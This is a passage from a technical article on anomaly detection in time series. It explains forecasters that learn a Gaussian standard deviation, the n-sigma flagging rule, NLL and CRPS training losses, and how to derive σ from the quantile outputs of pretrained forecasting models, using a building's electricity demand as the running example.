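# Forecasting with a learned Gaussian standard deviation and flagging anomalies at n sigma

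## What a predicted standard deviation is and how it flags anomalies

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for observations that depart from normal behaviour. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, list uses such as detecting card fraud, network intrusion, damaged machinery and disease outbreaks. In a time series (a quantity measured repeatedly over time), a common method is to forecast each value from earlier ones and raise an alarm when the measurement is too far from the forecast. The right threshold depends on how accurate the forecast usually is at that moment. A forecaster, which may be a statistical model or a neural network, can estimate this accuracy itself by outputting both an expected value and a standard deviation for each time step. The standard deviation gives the typical size of the error.

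### From a forecast to a flag

Suppose a forecaster predicts a building's electricity demand for each hour. It outputs 200 kW with a standard deviation of 5 kW for 3 a.m., and 500 kW with a standard deviation of 20 kW for 2 p.m., when people, lifts and cooling make demand less regular. The 200 kW and 500 kW are point forecasts, written μ, the single value predicted for each time step, and the 5 kW and 20 kW are the predicted standard deviations, written σ. The residual is the difference between an observation y and its point forecast, so a reading of 212 kW at 3 a.m. has a residual of 12 kW. The predicted variance, σ², is the forecaster's estimate of the average squared residual.

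These two numbers describe a whole predictive distribution, the probabilities that a forecaster gives to all possible values of the next observation, once one assumes a shape for it. The usual assumption is the Gaussian or bell curve (statisticians also call it the normal distribution, an unlucky name in a field where "normal" means ordinary). Its height at a value y is

f(y) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²)),

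so μ fixes the centre and σ the width. Under this curve 68.3% of observations fall within one σ of μ, 95.4% within two and 99.7% within three. The 3 a.m. forecast therefore commits the forecaster to something that one can check against the meter: on about two nights in three, demand should lie between 195 and 205 kW.

Dividing the residual by σ gives the z-score, z = (y − μ)/σ, which measures the error in units of its expected size. The 212 kW reading has a z-score of 12/5 = 2.4. The n-sigma rule flags an observation when |z| exceeds a chosen number n. With n = 3, the rule accepts readings from 185 to 215 kW at 3 a.m. and from 440 to 560 kW at 2 p.m.

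*A review on outlier/anomaly detection in time series data* (Blázquez-García, Conde and colleagues, 2020) describes the most popular definition of a point outlier as a value whose distance from its expected value exceeds a threshold τ. The n-sigma rule sets τ = nσ. The review also notes that a detector can judge a new reading as soon as it arrives if it computes the expected value from past data alone. Commercial monitoring tools such as CloudWatch, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), work in much the same way. The user enters a number of standard deviations, and a larger number widens the band of expected values. The expected values come from a model that AWS trains on up to two weeks of history and that accounts for hourly, daily and weekly patterns.

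### Why one standard deviation for all hours fails

Suppose demand is 40 kW above the forecast. At 2 p.m., when the predicted σ is 20 kW, that is a 2σ deviation. Deviations at least that large, in either direction, happen by chance on about one afternoon in 22. At 3 a.m., when the predicted σ is 5 kW, the same 40 kW is an 8σ deviation, which practically never happens under a Gaussian, so it is a very strong sign of an anomaly.

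A simpler forecaster has constant variance, with one σ for all time steps. The obvious estimate of σ is the root mean square of all past residuals. For the two hours in the example, this gives √((5² + 20²)/2) ≈ 14.6 kW and a three-sigma limit of about 44 kW at any time of day. The table compares this limit with the limits from input-dependent variance, where σ changes with the input (here, the hour).

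| | 3 a.m. | 2 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 200 kW | 500 kW |
| Three-sigma band, σ for each hour | 185 to 215 kW | 440 to 560 kW |
| Three-sigma band, one pooled σ | 156 to 244 kW | 456 to 544 kW |
| z-score of a 40 kW deviation, σ for each hour | 8 | 2 |
| z-score of a 40 kW deviation, one pooled σ | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Normal readings flagged, σ for each hour | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Normal readings flagged, one pooled σ | practically none | 2.9% |

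With the pooled σ, the rule misses the night event because 40 kW is below the 44 kW limit. A deviation at 3 a.m. has to reach almost nine of that hour's own standard deviations to be flagged. In the afternoon, the rule flags ordinary swings beyond 2.2 of the hour's own standard deviations, which causes about ten false alarms a year at 2 p.m. alone, compared with one a year with the correct σ.

No single limit works for both night and afternoon. A 15 kW limit suits the night but would flag 45% of normal afternoon readings. A 60 kW limit suits the afternoon but misses night deviations of up to 12σ. The problem is also hard to see in averages. Across all readings, 93% fall within two pooled standard deviations, close to the 95.4% expected for a Gaussian, but the share is 100% at night and 86% in the afternoon.

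The forecaster does even worse if it ignores the hour altogether and outputs one μ as well as one σ. The mean load over the two hours is 350 kW, with a standard deviation of about 151 kW. A reading of 500 kW at 3 a.m., an afternoon's load in an empty building, then has a z-score of about 1, compared with 60 under the 3 a.m. forecast. Ruff and colleagues call such a reading a contextual anomaly. Their example is a mean daily temperature below freezing, which is ordinary in Antarctica and anomalous in the Amazon rainforest. They formalize the idea by replacing the distribution of normal values with one conditional on the context, and time series are their most prominent case.

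Shewhart (1931) dealt with a version of this problem in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*. He took 204 measurements of the electrical resistance of an insulating material. The standard deviation of the whole set was 465 megohms, but his estimate from groups of four consecutive measurements was 328 megohms. He used the smaller figure because any change in the average during the measurements inflates the standard deviation of the whole set, which widens the limits and makes the test less sensitive to the changes it is meant to detect.

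### What "anomaly" means here

Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026) point out in *When lookout sees crackle* that statisticians have not agreed on a definition of an anomaly, and they propose a formal one. Given a probability density f, an observation y is anomalous if Pr(f(Y) ≤ f(y)) < α, where Y is a random draw from f and α is a small threshold. In other words, y is anomalous if a random draw from f would rarely have a density as low as y's.

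For a Gaussian predictive distribution, this definition becomes the n-sigma rule. The density falls steadily on both sides of μ, so the values with lower density than y are those farther from μ than y is. The probability in the definition is therefore the chance of a residual at least as large in magnitude as the observed one, which depends only on |z|. It is below α exactly when |z| > n, for the n that matches α, and n = 3 corresponds to α = 0.27%. Comparing probabilities rather than densities matters when σ varies. The density curve at 3 a.m. is four times as tall as the one at 2 p.m., so a single density cutoff that flags afternoon values beyond 3σ would flag night values only beyond about 3.4σ.

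Whether a reading is an anomaly in this sense depends on the model as well as the reading. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2022) illustrates this with an instrument that measures a quantity whose true value is 100, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1. It treats readings between 98 and 102 as normal. A reading of 103 could be noise, since 0.13% of measurements would be 103 or higher, while 105 could count as an anomaly, since fewer than one in three million would be 105 or higher. If the errors are instead assumed to follow a Laplace distribution with the same variance but fatter tails, more than one in 2,500 measurements would be 105 or higher.

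A flag means that the model of normal behaviour gave the observation a low probability. It does not mean that something is broken, since a flag at 3 a.m. could come from a faulty meter or from a cleaning crew on a new schedule. Blázquez-García and colleagues separate outliers that an analyst wants to delete or correct, such as sensor transmission errors, from those the analyst is looking for, such as fraud. The n-sigma rule flags both in the same way. A large z-score also doesn't measure how much the event matters. For example, 20 kW of extra load at 3 a.m. is 4σ and may be a few lights that someone left on.

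A real fault can also go unflagged. A motor fault that adds 30 kW at 2 p.m. has a z-score of only 1.5, so the rule misses it every day. Olteanu and colleagues give the example of a sensor that stops updating and repeats a plausible value for a while. Each reading is normal by itself and only the repetition is suspicious, so a rule that judges one observation at a time is unlikely to catch the fault.

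### False alarms, misses and calibration

By the definition above, every flag is correct, because the observation was improbable under the model. Counting a detector's mistakes therefore requires a second standard, based on whether the reading came from the building's normal operation or from some other cause. A person usually has to find this out afterwards. The false alarm rate is the share of normal observations that the rule flags, and the miss rate is the share of anomalous observations that it doesn't flag. With the same forecaster, a larger n lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate.

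A given n produces its expected false alarm rate only if σ is correct. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 68.3% of observations fall within one σ of a calibrated Gaussian forecaster's mean. Suppose the forecaster predicts a σ of 5 kW for 3 a.m., but the residuals have a standard deviation of 10 kW. The three-sigma limit of 15 kW is then only 1.5 true standard deviations, and the rule flags about 13% of normal nights, some fifty times the intended share. If σ is too large instead, the detector raises fewer alarms and misses more anomalies. This failure is harder to notice because a good detector also raises few alarms.

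### Where the method comes from

The rule grew out of factory quality control. Around 1920 Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone system, learned that adjusting a process after every deviation could increase the variation. It asked the physicist Walter Shewhart when to act and when to leave the process alone, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's entry *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008). His answer was the control chart, a plot of measurements in time order with a limit on each side of the average. NIST's *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?* dates the memorandum in which he sketched it to 16 May 1924. Points outside the limits suggest an "assignable" cause worth looking for, and the remaining variation is left to chance. Shewhart set the limits at three standard deviations for economic reasons. In his 1931 book he weighs the cost of looking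 for trouble that does not exist against the cost of overlooking trouble that does, and reports that in his experience three "seems to be an acceptable economic value". The only theory he cites for the figure is Tchebycheff's theorem, which guarantees that more than 1 − 1/3², or about 89%, of values lie within three standard deviations for a distribution of any shape. Because he chose three based on the costs of making telephone equipment, a building manager has no particular reason to use the same limit.

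Shewhart's charts assume a process that should stay the same from one hour to the next, but a building's demand changes. In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994), Nix and Weigend gave a neural network that forecasts the mean a second output for the variance and trained the two together, an early way to let σ vary with the input.

To use such a detector, one first trains a forecaster to output μ and σ, and fixes the training if it has degraded either of them. One then compares the predicted σ with residuals on held-out data that was not used to fit the point forecast, and corrects σ where it is off. Choosing n amounts to choosing a false alarm rate only after these steps. Even then the rate needs monitoring, because real forecast errors are seldom exactly Gaussian and the way buildings use power changes.

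## Building and training a forecaster that outputs a standard deviation

### One σ from past residuals

Any forecaster that outputs only a point forecast can detect anomalies if σ is set to a constant estimated from its past residuals. A constant σ has faults, but it takes almost no extra work, so a learned σ is worth training only if it performs better.

*ARIMA_PLUS* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of this kind that Google offers in BigQuery, its cloud data warehouse. The software splits a series into holiday effects, seasonal patterns, step changes and a trend. It fits the trend with an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model, which forecasts a series from its recent values and recent forecast errors. The expected value is the sum of these parts. The ARIMA fit also produces a σ, and the detector assumes that past residuals follow a Gaussian with mean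 zero and this single σ.

Users choose a probability threshold instead of n. For each reading, the detector computes an anomaly probability, P = |1 − 2Φ(z)|, where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Since Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z), P equals 2Φ(|z|) − 1, the chance that a normal reading would fall closer to the forecast than the observed one. The 212 kW reading at 3 a.m., with a z-score of 2.4, has P = 0.984.

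The detector flags a reading when P exceeds a threshold P*. Solving 2Φ(|z|) − 1 > P* for |z| gives

|z| > Φ⁻¹((1 + P*)/2),

so this is an n-sigma rule with n = Φ⁻¹((1 + P*)/2). The default threshold in Google Cloud's *The ML.DETECT_ANOMALIES function* is 0.95, which makes n = 1.96. At that setting the rule flags 5% of normal readings, about 438 hours a year in an hourly series. A user who wants three sigma has to enter 0.9973.

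Cheng and colleagues give a different half-width for the band of accepted values, Φ⁻¹(1 − P*/2)·σ, which appears to be a mistake. At the default threshold the half-width is 0.06σ, so 95% of normal readings would fall outside the band. The band also narrows as the threshold rises, whereas Google Cloud documents that a larger threshold widens it. The formula would be right if P* stood for the share of normal readings outside the band.

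One can check this against sample output in Google Cloud's tutorial *Perform anomaly detection with a multivariate time-series forecasting model*, which uses Seattle's daily temperatures and a threshold of 0.6. One day has a reading of 73.4 degrees, a band from 71.70 to 76.61 and an anomaly probability of 0.2048. The centre of the band is 74.16, so the residual is −0.76. A probability of 0.2048 corresponds to |z| = 0.26, so σ is about 2.91 degrees. The half-width of the band, 2.45 degrees, is therefore 0.84σ, which matches Φ⁻¹((1 + 0.6)/2) = 0.84. The printed formula would have given 0.52σ, or 1.53 degrees.

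The name "anomaly probability" is also misleading. The value is the chance that a normal reading would lie closer to the forecast, so one reading in twenty reaches 0.95 even in a building with no faults. Google Cloud, however, interprets 0.95 as "a 95% probability that the given time series data value is an anomaly".

A constant σ estimated from the training data tends to be too small, because the model was fitted to those data and will make larger errors on new data. Residuals from held-out data give a better estimate.

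### A second output for σ

A small improvement is to keep a table with one σ for each hour of the day, such as 5 kW for 3 a.m. and 20 kW for 2 p.m., computed as the root mean square of that hour's past residuals. An estimate of σ from N independent Gaussian residuals has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2N), so a year of data, with 365 residuals per hour, gives each σ an error of about 4%. But demand also depends on the weekday and the weather. Splitting by weekday as well leaves 52 residuals in each of 168 groups and raises the error to 10%. Adding ten temperature bands leaves about five residuals per group and raises the error to 31%.

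A neural network with a second output avoids the table. It learns σ as a function of the same inputs it uses for μ, so its estimate of σ for one hour and temperature also uses data from similar hours and temperatures. For each time step, the last layer outputs μ and a second number, c. Because c can be any real number, another function has to turn it into a positive σ.

The network's raw output c is usually converted to a positive σ with one of two functions. With the exponential, σ = eᶜ, c is the logarithm of σ, so adding 1 to c multiplies σ by 2.72. The softplus function, σ = ln(1 + eᶜ), is close to eᶜ when c is very negative and close to c when c is large. At c = 5, the exponential gives 148 and softplus gives 5.007, so a badly trained network is less likely to produce absurd values with softplus. *HALO* (Cataldo, 2026) adds a second output, computed with softplus, to three existing neural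 forecasters.

Neither function stops σ from approaching zero, which causes trouble in training. If a meter sticks at one value for a week, the network can forecast each reading exactly, and the loss derived below then falls without limit as σ shrinks. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with a large pretrained forecaster that output a mixture of Student-t distributions, which have fatter tails than a Gaussian. A variance term in the formula made training diverge when predictions approached zero, and the team dropped that output layer.

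Adding a floor, σ = σ_min + ln(1 + eᶜ), is a simple way to keep σ from shrinking toward zero. The resolution of the measuring instrument can guide the choice of σ_min. A meter that reports whole kilowatts has a rounding error spread evenly over ±0.5 kW, with a standard deviation of 1/√12 ≈ 0.29 kW. No forecast of its readings can reliably be more accurate than that unless the load is constant, so 0.29 kW is a sensible σ_min.

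#### Scaling

Networks train more easily on inputs of about the same size, so most forecasters first rescale each series. The method Cataldo uses subtracts the mean m of the recent window and divides by its standard deviation v. The network's outputs, μ′ and σ′, are then in scaled units and have to be converted back using μ = μ′v + m and σ = σ′v. Suppose the building's recent readings have m = 350 kW and v = 150 kW. For 2 p.m. the network might output μ′ = 1.0 and σ′ = 0.133, which become 500 kW and 20 kW. Adding m to σ, or forgetting to multiply it by v, would break the detector but leave the point forecast unchanged. A floor on σ in kilowatts also has to be applied after this conversion.

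Converting σ to kilowatts by multiplying it by v adds ln v to the loss for that series and leaves the gradients for the network's outputs unchanged. A factory that uses a hundred times as much power as an office therefore doesn't dominate training on both, whereas with squared error in kilowatts it would count ten thousand times as much. However, a single faulty reading of 5,000 kW in a one-week window would raise v from 150 to about 390 kW, and σ with it, unless the network learned to compensate.

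#### Sharing layers

The mean and standard deviation can come from one network or from two. Ethier (2025), in *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty*, compared the options on a different problem, predicting how much a radio signal weakens between transmitter and receiver. Each design had three inputs and about 4,500 parameters. Ethier used 720,000 drive-test measurements from six British places, repeatedly training on five places and testing on the sixth. A single network with both outputs had a validation loss (the Gaussian NLL) of 3.37, compared with 3.41 for a network with a shared first layer and separate later layers, and 3.46 for two independent networks.

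The lowest attainable loss rises with ln σ, so the gap of 0.09 corresponds to about a 9% increase in σ. The 95% intervals on the test places differed by about as much, with an average width of 32.5 decibels for the independent networks and 29.6 for the shared one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because Ethier held the total number of parameters equal, so each independent network had 45 neurons per layer while the shared one had 64. The independent networks' results also varied ten times as much between runs.

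In Cataldo's results on electricity prices, by contrast, two full copies of a forecaster, one for each output, had slightly lower average errors than one forecaster with two final layers. The difference was at most 1.5%, and the two copies needed about twice the parameters. Sharing everything except the last layer is therefore a reasonable starting point, although it lets a badly behaved σ disturb the training of μ.

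#### One step ahead or many

σ also depends on the forecast horizon. In Google's temperature tutorial, the half-width of the band for new data grows from 2.45 degrees on the first day to 3.12 on the second and 3.44 on the third, so even this "constant" σ rises from 2.9 to 4.1 degrees over the three days. A one-hour-ahead forecast of the building's load usually has smaller residuals than a day-ahead forecast, so the same fault has a larger z-score.

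One-step forecasts can miss all but the start of a lasting fault. Suppose a broken valve adds 100 kW from 1 p.m. onwards. The forecast for 2 p.m. takes the inflated 1 p.m. reading as input and may carry the excess forward, so that only the first hour stands out. The fault doesn't affect a forecast for the whole day made at midnight, but that forecast's σ is larger. Running both takes little extra compute.

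A forecaster can produce many steps by feeding each forecast back in as the next input. If it feeds back only μ, the σ for the fifth hour leaves out the uncertainty from the first four. Including that uncertainty requires feeding back a random draw at each step and repeating the whole run many times. A forecaster can instead output all 24 pairs of μ and σ at once and average the loss over them, as Cataldo does. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes the same change in a large pretrained model from Google. Earlier versions generated forecasts a block at a time, which was slow and let errors accumulate, while this one produces the whole horizon in one pass.

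A separate σ for each of 24 hours doesn't describe how the errors are correlated. If each hour has a σ of 20 kW, the σ of the day's total is 98 kWh if the errors are independent and 480 kWh if they are perfectly correlated. Checking a daily total therefore requires knowing the correlations, though checking single readings does not. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) argue in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that many operational tasks need whole simulated paths for this reason.

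### The Gaussian negative log-likelihood

Training needs a single number that falls when μ and σ improve. The usual choice starts from f(y), the Gaussian density given earlier, evaluated at the observed value. This is high when the forecaster considered the observation likely. The density of a whole sequence is the product of the densities of each value given the earlier ones, so the best forecaster by this standard is the one with the largest product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns a search for the largest value into a search for the smallest. For one observation the result is

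−ln f(y) = ln σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2π).

The last term is about 0.92 for every forecast, so it can be left out of training, though Ethier's figures include it. The other two terms make up the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL). The first rises with σ, and the second rises when the residual is large compared with σ.

If σ is the same for every hour, only the squared residuals in the NLL vary, so minimizing the NLL gives the same μ as ordinary least-squares training. McCulloch and Kuhl (2025) write out this equivalence in *Discovering uncertainty* before letting the variance depend on the input.

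The gradients of the NLL determine how training adjusts each output:

∂L/∂μ = −(y − μ)/σ²

∂L/∂σ = 1/σ − (y − μ)²/σ³ = (1 − z²)/σ.

For a network that outputs ln σ, the second gradient becomes 1 − z². Gradient descent therefore raises σ for a reading with |z| above 1 and lowers it for a reading with |z| below 1, until z² averages 1.

The table works through one observation that lies 40 kW above the forecast, for four values of σ.

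| σ (kW) | z | ln σ | (y − μ)²/(2σ²) | Loss | Gradient for ln σ | Gradient for μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2.30 | 8.00 | 10.30 | −15 | −0.400 |
| 20 | 2 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | −3 | −0.100 |
| 40 | 1 | 3.69 | 0.50 | 4.19 | 0 | −0.025 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 4.38 | 0.13 | 4.51 | 0.75 | −0.006 |

The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the residual, and it rises more when σ is too small than when it is too large by the same factor. For a residual of size 40, the loss is 0.81 above its minimum at σ = 20, 0.32 above it at σ = 80, and 6.11 above it at σ = 10.

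#### What σ converges to

A network can't match σ to each residual, because it outputs σ before the reading arrives. It can only match σ to the typical residual for inputs of that kind. Suppose the residuals on four similar afternoons are −28, 4, 20 and −20 kW. Their mean square is m = 400, and the average loss is ln σ + m/(2σ²). Its derivative, 1/σ − m/σ³, is zero when σ² = m, so the best σ is 20 kW. With unlimited data the same calculation gives, for each input x,

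σ²(x) = E[(y − μ(x))² | x],

the expected squared residual. Nothing in this step uses the Gaussian shape. For errors of any distribution with a finite variance, the loss is lowest when μ is the true mean and σ is the true standard deviation. The shape matters only when one converts a z-score into a probability.

If μ is wrong, the expected squared residual has two parts:

E[(y − μ)² | x] = Var(y | x) + (E[y | x] − μ)².

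The learned σ includes both the noise in the data and the forecaster's own error. Suppose demand at 2 p.m. averages 500 kW with a standard deviation of 20 kW, but the model forecasts 485 kW. The best σ is then √(20² + 15²) = 25 kW, and the three-sigma band runs from 410 to 560 kW, instead of the 440 to 560 kW that the true mean and standard deviation would give. The upper limit is the same, so the detector catches rises equally well, but it misses a fall to 420 kW, which is four true standard deviations below the mean.

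Nix and Weigend saw this effect on laser measurements whose only noise was known rounding error. The learned σ was largest where the model fitted badly. Ethier found the largest predicted variances on links with a clear line of sight, which are physically the easiest to forecast, and attributes this to the small number of such links in the training data. A large σ in such cases is useful, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. The loss has no term for inputs missing from the training data, so σ there is whatever the network extrapolates. For a building that has never been through a heatwave, the forecaster may well output a small σ on the first day at 40°C.

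#### How σ changes the point forecast

The gradient for μ contains a factor 1/σ², so a residual affects μ less in hours when the predicted σ is large. A 40 kW error produces a gradient of magnitude 40/20² = 0.1 at 2 p.m., when σ is 20 kW, and one sixteen times as large, 40/5² = 1.6, at 3 a.m., when σ is 5 kW. Statisticians have long weighted regressions this way because precise measurements carry more information. Nix and Weigend report that the weighting improved forecasts of new data in both their tests.

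More recent forecasting evidence is also favourable. Cataldo added a σ output to a transformer, a graph network and a convolutional network, and tested them on five electricity price markets. Mean squared error and mean absolute error improved in 28 of 30 comparisons, and both exceptions came from the transformer on the German market. Average squared error fell by between 2.6% and 16.5%, depending on the model. The graph network used a Laplace distribution, and the other two used a modified Gaussian loss that is more stable than the standard one. Every figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Ethier's radio forecasts had the same typical error with a learned σ as with a constant one. Cataldo also cites an earlier study outside time series in which learning σ made the mean predictions less accurate, so a builder should train a point-only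 version for comparison.

### Proper scoring rules

If a loss is flawed, a network can learn to lower it without forecasting better. Without the ln σ term, a network could bring the NLL close to zero by making σ enormous. If only the ln σ term were left, without the squared-error term, it could keep lowering the loss by shrinking σ toward zero. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery set out the general theory of these rules in 2007.

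The log-likelihood is strictly proper. Let g be the true density and f the forecast. Forecasting f instead of g raises the expected negative log-likelihood by −E[ln(f(Y)/g(Y))], where Y is drawn from g. For any positive u, ln u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Hence E[ln(f(Y)/g(Y))] ≤ E[f(Y)/g(Y)] − 1 ≤ 0, because E[f(Y)/g(Y)] is the integral of f over the region where g is positive, which is at most 1. The increase is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when f and g agree.

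For a Gaussian with the correct mean and a σ that is k times the true one, the expected loss increases by ln k + 1/(2k²) − ½. This is 0.81 for k = ½ and 0.32 for k = 2, the same values as in the table, but now averaged over many readings. The guarantee applies to expected loss on new data, so a network that memorizes its training set can have a very low training loss and a σ that is far too small.

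#### The continuous ranked probability score

The main alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a forecast with cumulative distribution F, where F(x) is the probability it gives to values up to x,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx.

The indicator 1[x ≥ y] jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value, so the score measures how far the forecast's curve is from that step. For a Gaussian the integral has a closed form,

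CRPS = σ · [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian. The score is in the units of the data, and as σ approaches zero it becomes the absolute error |y − μ|. Datadog, the monitoring company whose researchers built Toto 2.0, reports it as a measure of the quality of probabilistic forecasts. For the residual of 40 kW, the CRPS is 34.4, 29.1, 24.1 and 26.5 kW at σ = 10, 20, 40 and 80.

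CRPS is also strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, so with unlimited clean data it leads to the same answer as the NLL. The two treat extreme readings differently. The gradient of the Gaussian CRPS with respect to σ is 2φ(z) − 1/√π, which lies between −0.56 and 0.23, while the gradient of the NLL, (1 − z²)/σ, falls without limit as |z| grows.

Suppose a meter fault at 2 p.m. produces a reading of 1,000 kW, 25σ above the forecast. Under the NLL, this reading pushes σ up as hard as 624 perfectly forecast readings push it down. Under CRPS, it offsets only about 2.4 such readings. If one of 1,000 otherwise normal afternoons has this fault, the best σ rises from 20 to 25.5 kW under the NLL, but only to 20.04 kW under CRPS. Training data often contain the anomalies that the detector should find, and these anomalies widen the limits used to flag them.

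A drawback of the lower sensitivity is that CRPS penalizes underestimating σ less than overestimating it. With the correct mean, a σ at half its true value raises the expected CRPS by 8%, while a σ at twice its true value raises it by 16%. The NLL penalizes the underestimate more. For a three-sigma detector, halving σ raises the false alarm rate from 0.27% to 13%, so CRPS is more lenient on the error that causes far more false alarms. A reasonable plan is to remove obvious faults from the data and train with the NLL, and to try CRPS when the data can't be cleaned.

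### Getting σ from models that output quantiles

Many forecasters don't output a σ at all. They output quantiles, values that the next observation should fall below with a stated probability. The 0.9 quantile at 2 p.m., written q90, is the load that demand should stay under on nine afternoons in ten. Such models train on the pinball loss, which for a level τ and a predicted quantile q is

ρ = (y − q)(τ − 1[y < q]).

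With q90 = 525.6 kW, the pinball loss is 0.9 × 14.4 = 13.0 for a reading of 540 kW and 0.1 × 25.6 = 2.6 for a reading of 500 kW. The gradient with respect to q is −0.9 for a reading above the quantile and 0.1 for one below it, so the average gradient is zero when one reading in ten lies above q. As Khwaja and colleagues point out, the gradient doesn't depend on the size of the error, so this loss tolerates outliers as CRPS does. The pinball loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1 is half the CRPS.

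A Gaussian has its τ quantile at μ + σΦ⁻¹(τ), and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.2816. The distance from the 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile is therefore 2.563σ, so

σ = (q90 − q10)/2.563.

If the 10% and 90% quantiles at 2 p.m. are 474.4 and 525.6 kW, σ is 51.2/2.563 ≈ 20 kW. The model occasionally predicts neighbouring quantiles in the wrong order, and sorting them before calculating σ avoids a negative value.

The formula is valid only for Gaussian distributions. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution with a true standard deviation of 20 kW, q10 and q90 lie 22.8 kW on either side of the centre, and the formula gives σ = 17.8 kW. A three-sigma limit based on this σ flags 2.3% of normal readings, more than eight times the intended share. Other quantiles can show that the distribution isn't Gaussian. For a Gaussian, (q80 − q20)/1.683 gives the same σ, but for the Laplace errors it gives 15.4 kW. If q10 and q90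 are at unequal distances from the median, the distribution is skewed and no single σ describes both sides.

#### What current pretrained models output

Time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on many series so that they can forecast a new one without retraining, now mostly output quantiles. Earlier models learned distributions directly. DeepAR (Salinas and colleagues at Amazon, 2020) is a single recurrent network trained on many related series. For real-valued data, it outputs a Gaussian μ and σ at each step. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compared models on the 97 tasks of the GIFT-Eval benchmark by their quantile loss relative to a forecast that repeats the last season. DeepAR scored 0.853, well behind Amazon's newer Chronos-2 at 0.485 (lower is better).

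Among other pretrained models, Chen and Wang report that Lag-Llama and Moirai output a full distribution, the first Chronos outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of value bins, and Time-MoE outputs only a point forecast. For bins with centres vᵢ and probabilities pᵢ, the variance is σ² = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − μ)². For simulated paths, σ is the standard deviation of the samples at each step. For a point-only model, σ has to be estimated from past residuals. The survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) covers all these types, but in June 2026 Khwaja and colleagues called quantile outputs standard among the leading models.

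| Model | Output at each step | σ, if the shape is Gaussian | Widest band, as n |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 (Google) | 9 quantiles, 0.1 to 0.9 | (q90 − q10)/2.563 | 1.28 |
| Toto 2.0 (Datadog) | 9 quantiles, 0.1 to 0.9 | (q90 − q10)/2.563 | 1.28 |
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 21 quantiles, 0.01 to 0.99 | (q99 − q01)/4.653 | 2.33 |

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) uses quantiles so that the model can represent distributions of any shape, and includes the 0.01 and 0.99 levels to cover rare events better. The model predicts 21 quantiles in total, according to *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026). Flagging every reading outside the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles needs no Gaussian assumption, but even if the quantiles are exact, it flags 2% of normal readings, or about 175 a year for an hourly series.

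The last column of the table gives a reason to be cautious about a three-sigma rule on top of these models. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) note in *Foundation or Formula?* that the widest interval one can form from the TimesFM-3 output is 80%. A limit at 3σ is therefore an extrapolation from the middle of the distribution. They score the model with the pinball loss at its nine quantile levels and describe the loss as strictly proper, but two forecasts with the same nine quantiles get the same score even if their tails are very different.

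BigQuery already offers a detector that uses these models. Its default model is TimesFM 2.5, with TimesFM 3.0 in preview, and its default threshold is again 0.95 (Google Cloud, *The AI.DETECT_ANOMALIES function*). A 95% band needs the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles, which lie outside the nine that TimesFM-3 produces, so the detector's limits must depend on some assumption about the tails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the quantiles from five foundation models are calibrated.

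Toto 2.0 applies the function arcsinh, which compresses large values, to its scaled inputs and forecasts in the compressed units. To get σ, one has to convert the forecast quantiles back to kilowatts before applying the formula. The conversion is an increasing function, so it maps the 0.9 quantile in compressed units to the 0.9 quantile in kilowatts, but a standard deviation can't be converted this way.

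Whether to use a pretrained model or train one depends partly on how much history is available. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes and compared TimesFM-3 with classical methods over 12 steps. The classical methods did worst with only two seasonal cycles to learn from. With four or more cycles, an automatic ARIMA model was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on data from a seasonal ARIMA process, the most favourable case for ARIMA. A pretrained model, with σ computed from its quantiles, is therefore a natural choice for a new building with a few days of readings. A year of readings is enough to train a forecaster on the NLL and compare the two.

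## When training spoils the forecast or shrinks the standard deviation

Averaged over new data, the Gaussian NLL is lowest when μ is the true mean and σ the true standard deviation. Training instead lowers the average loss on a finite set of past readings, in small steps from a random starting point. Readings that the network fits badly can get so little weight that μ stays inaccurate there and σ stays large. A flexible network can also fit its training readings almost exactly, so that σ falls towards zero.

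### Neglect of badly fitted readings

The NLL weights each residual by 1/σ² when it trains μ, which makes sense if a large σ reflects noisy data. But early in training, σ is also large wherever μ is still wrong.

Suppose the forecaster is nearly right at night but still forecasts 400 kW for 2 p.m., when demand averages 500 kW. If σ adapts to the residuals, it reaches √(100² + 20²) ≈ 102 kW at 2 p.m., and the average gradient for μ has magnitude 100/102² ≈ 0.0096. At 3 a.m. the forecast is off by only 1 kW and σ is √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1 kW, so the gradient is 1/5.1² ≈ 0.038. The 1 kW error therefore produces a gradient about four times as large as the 100 kW error does, whereas with plain squared error its gradient would be a hundred times smaller.

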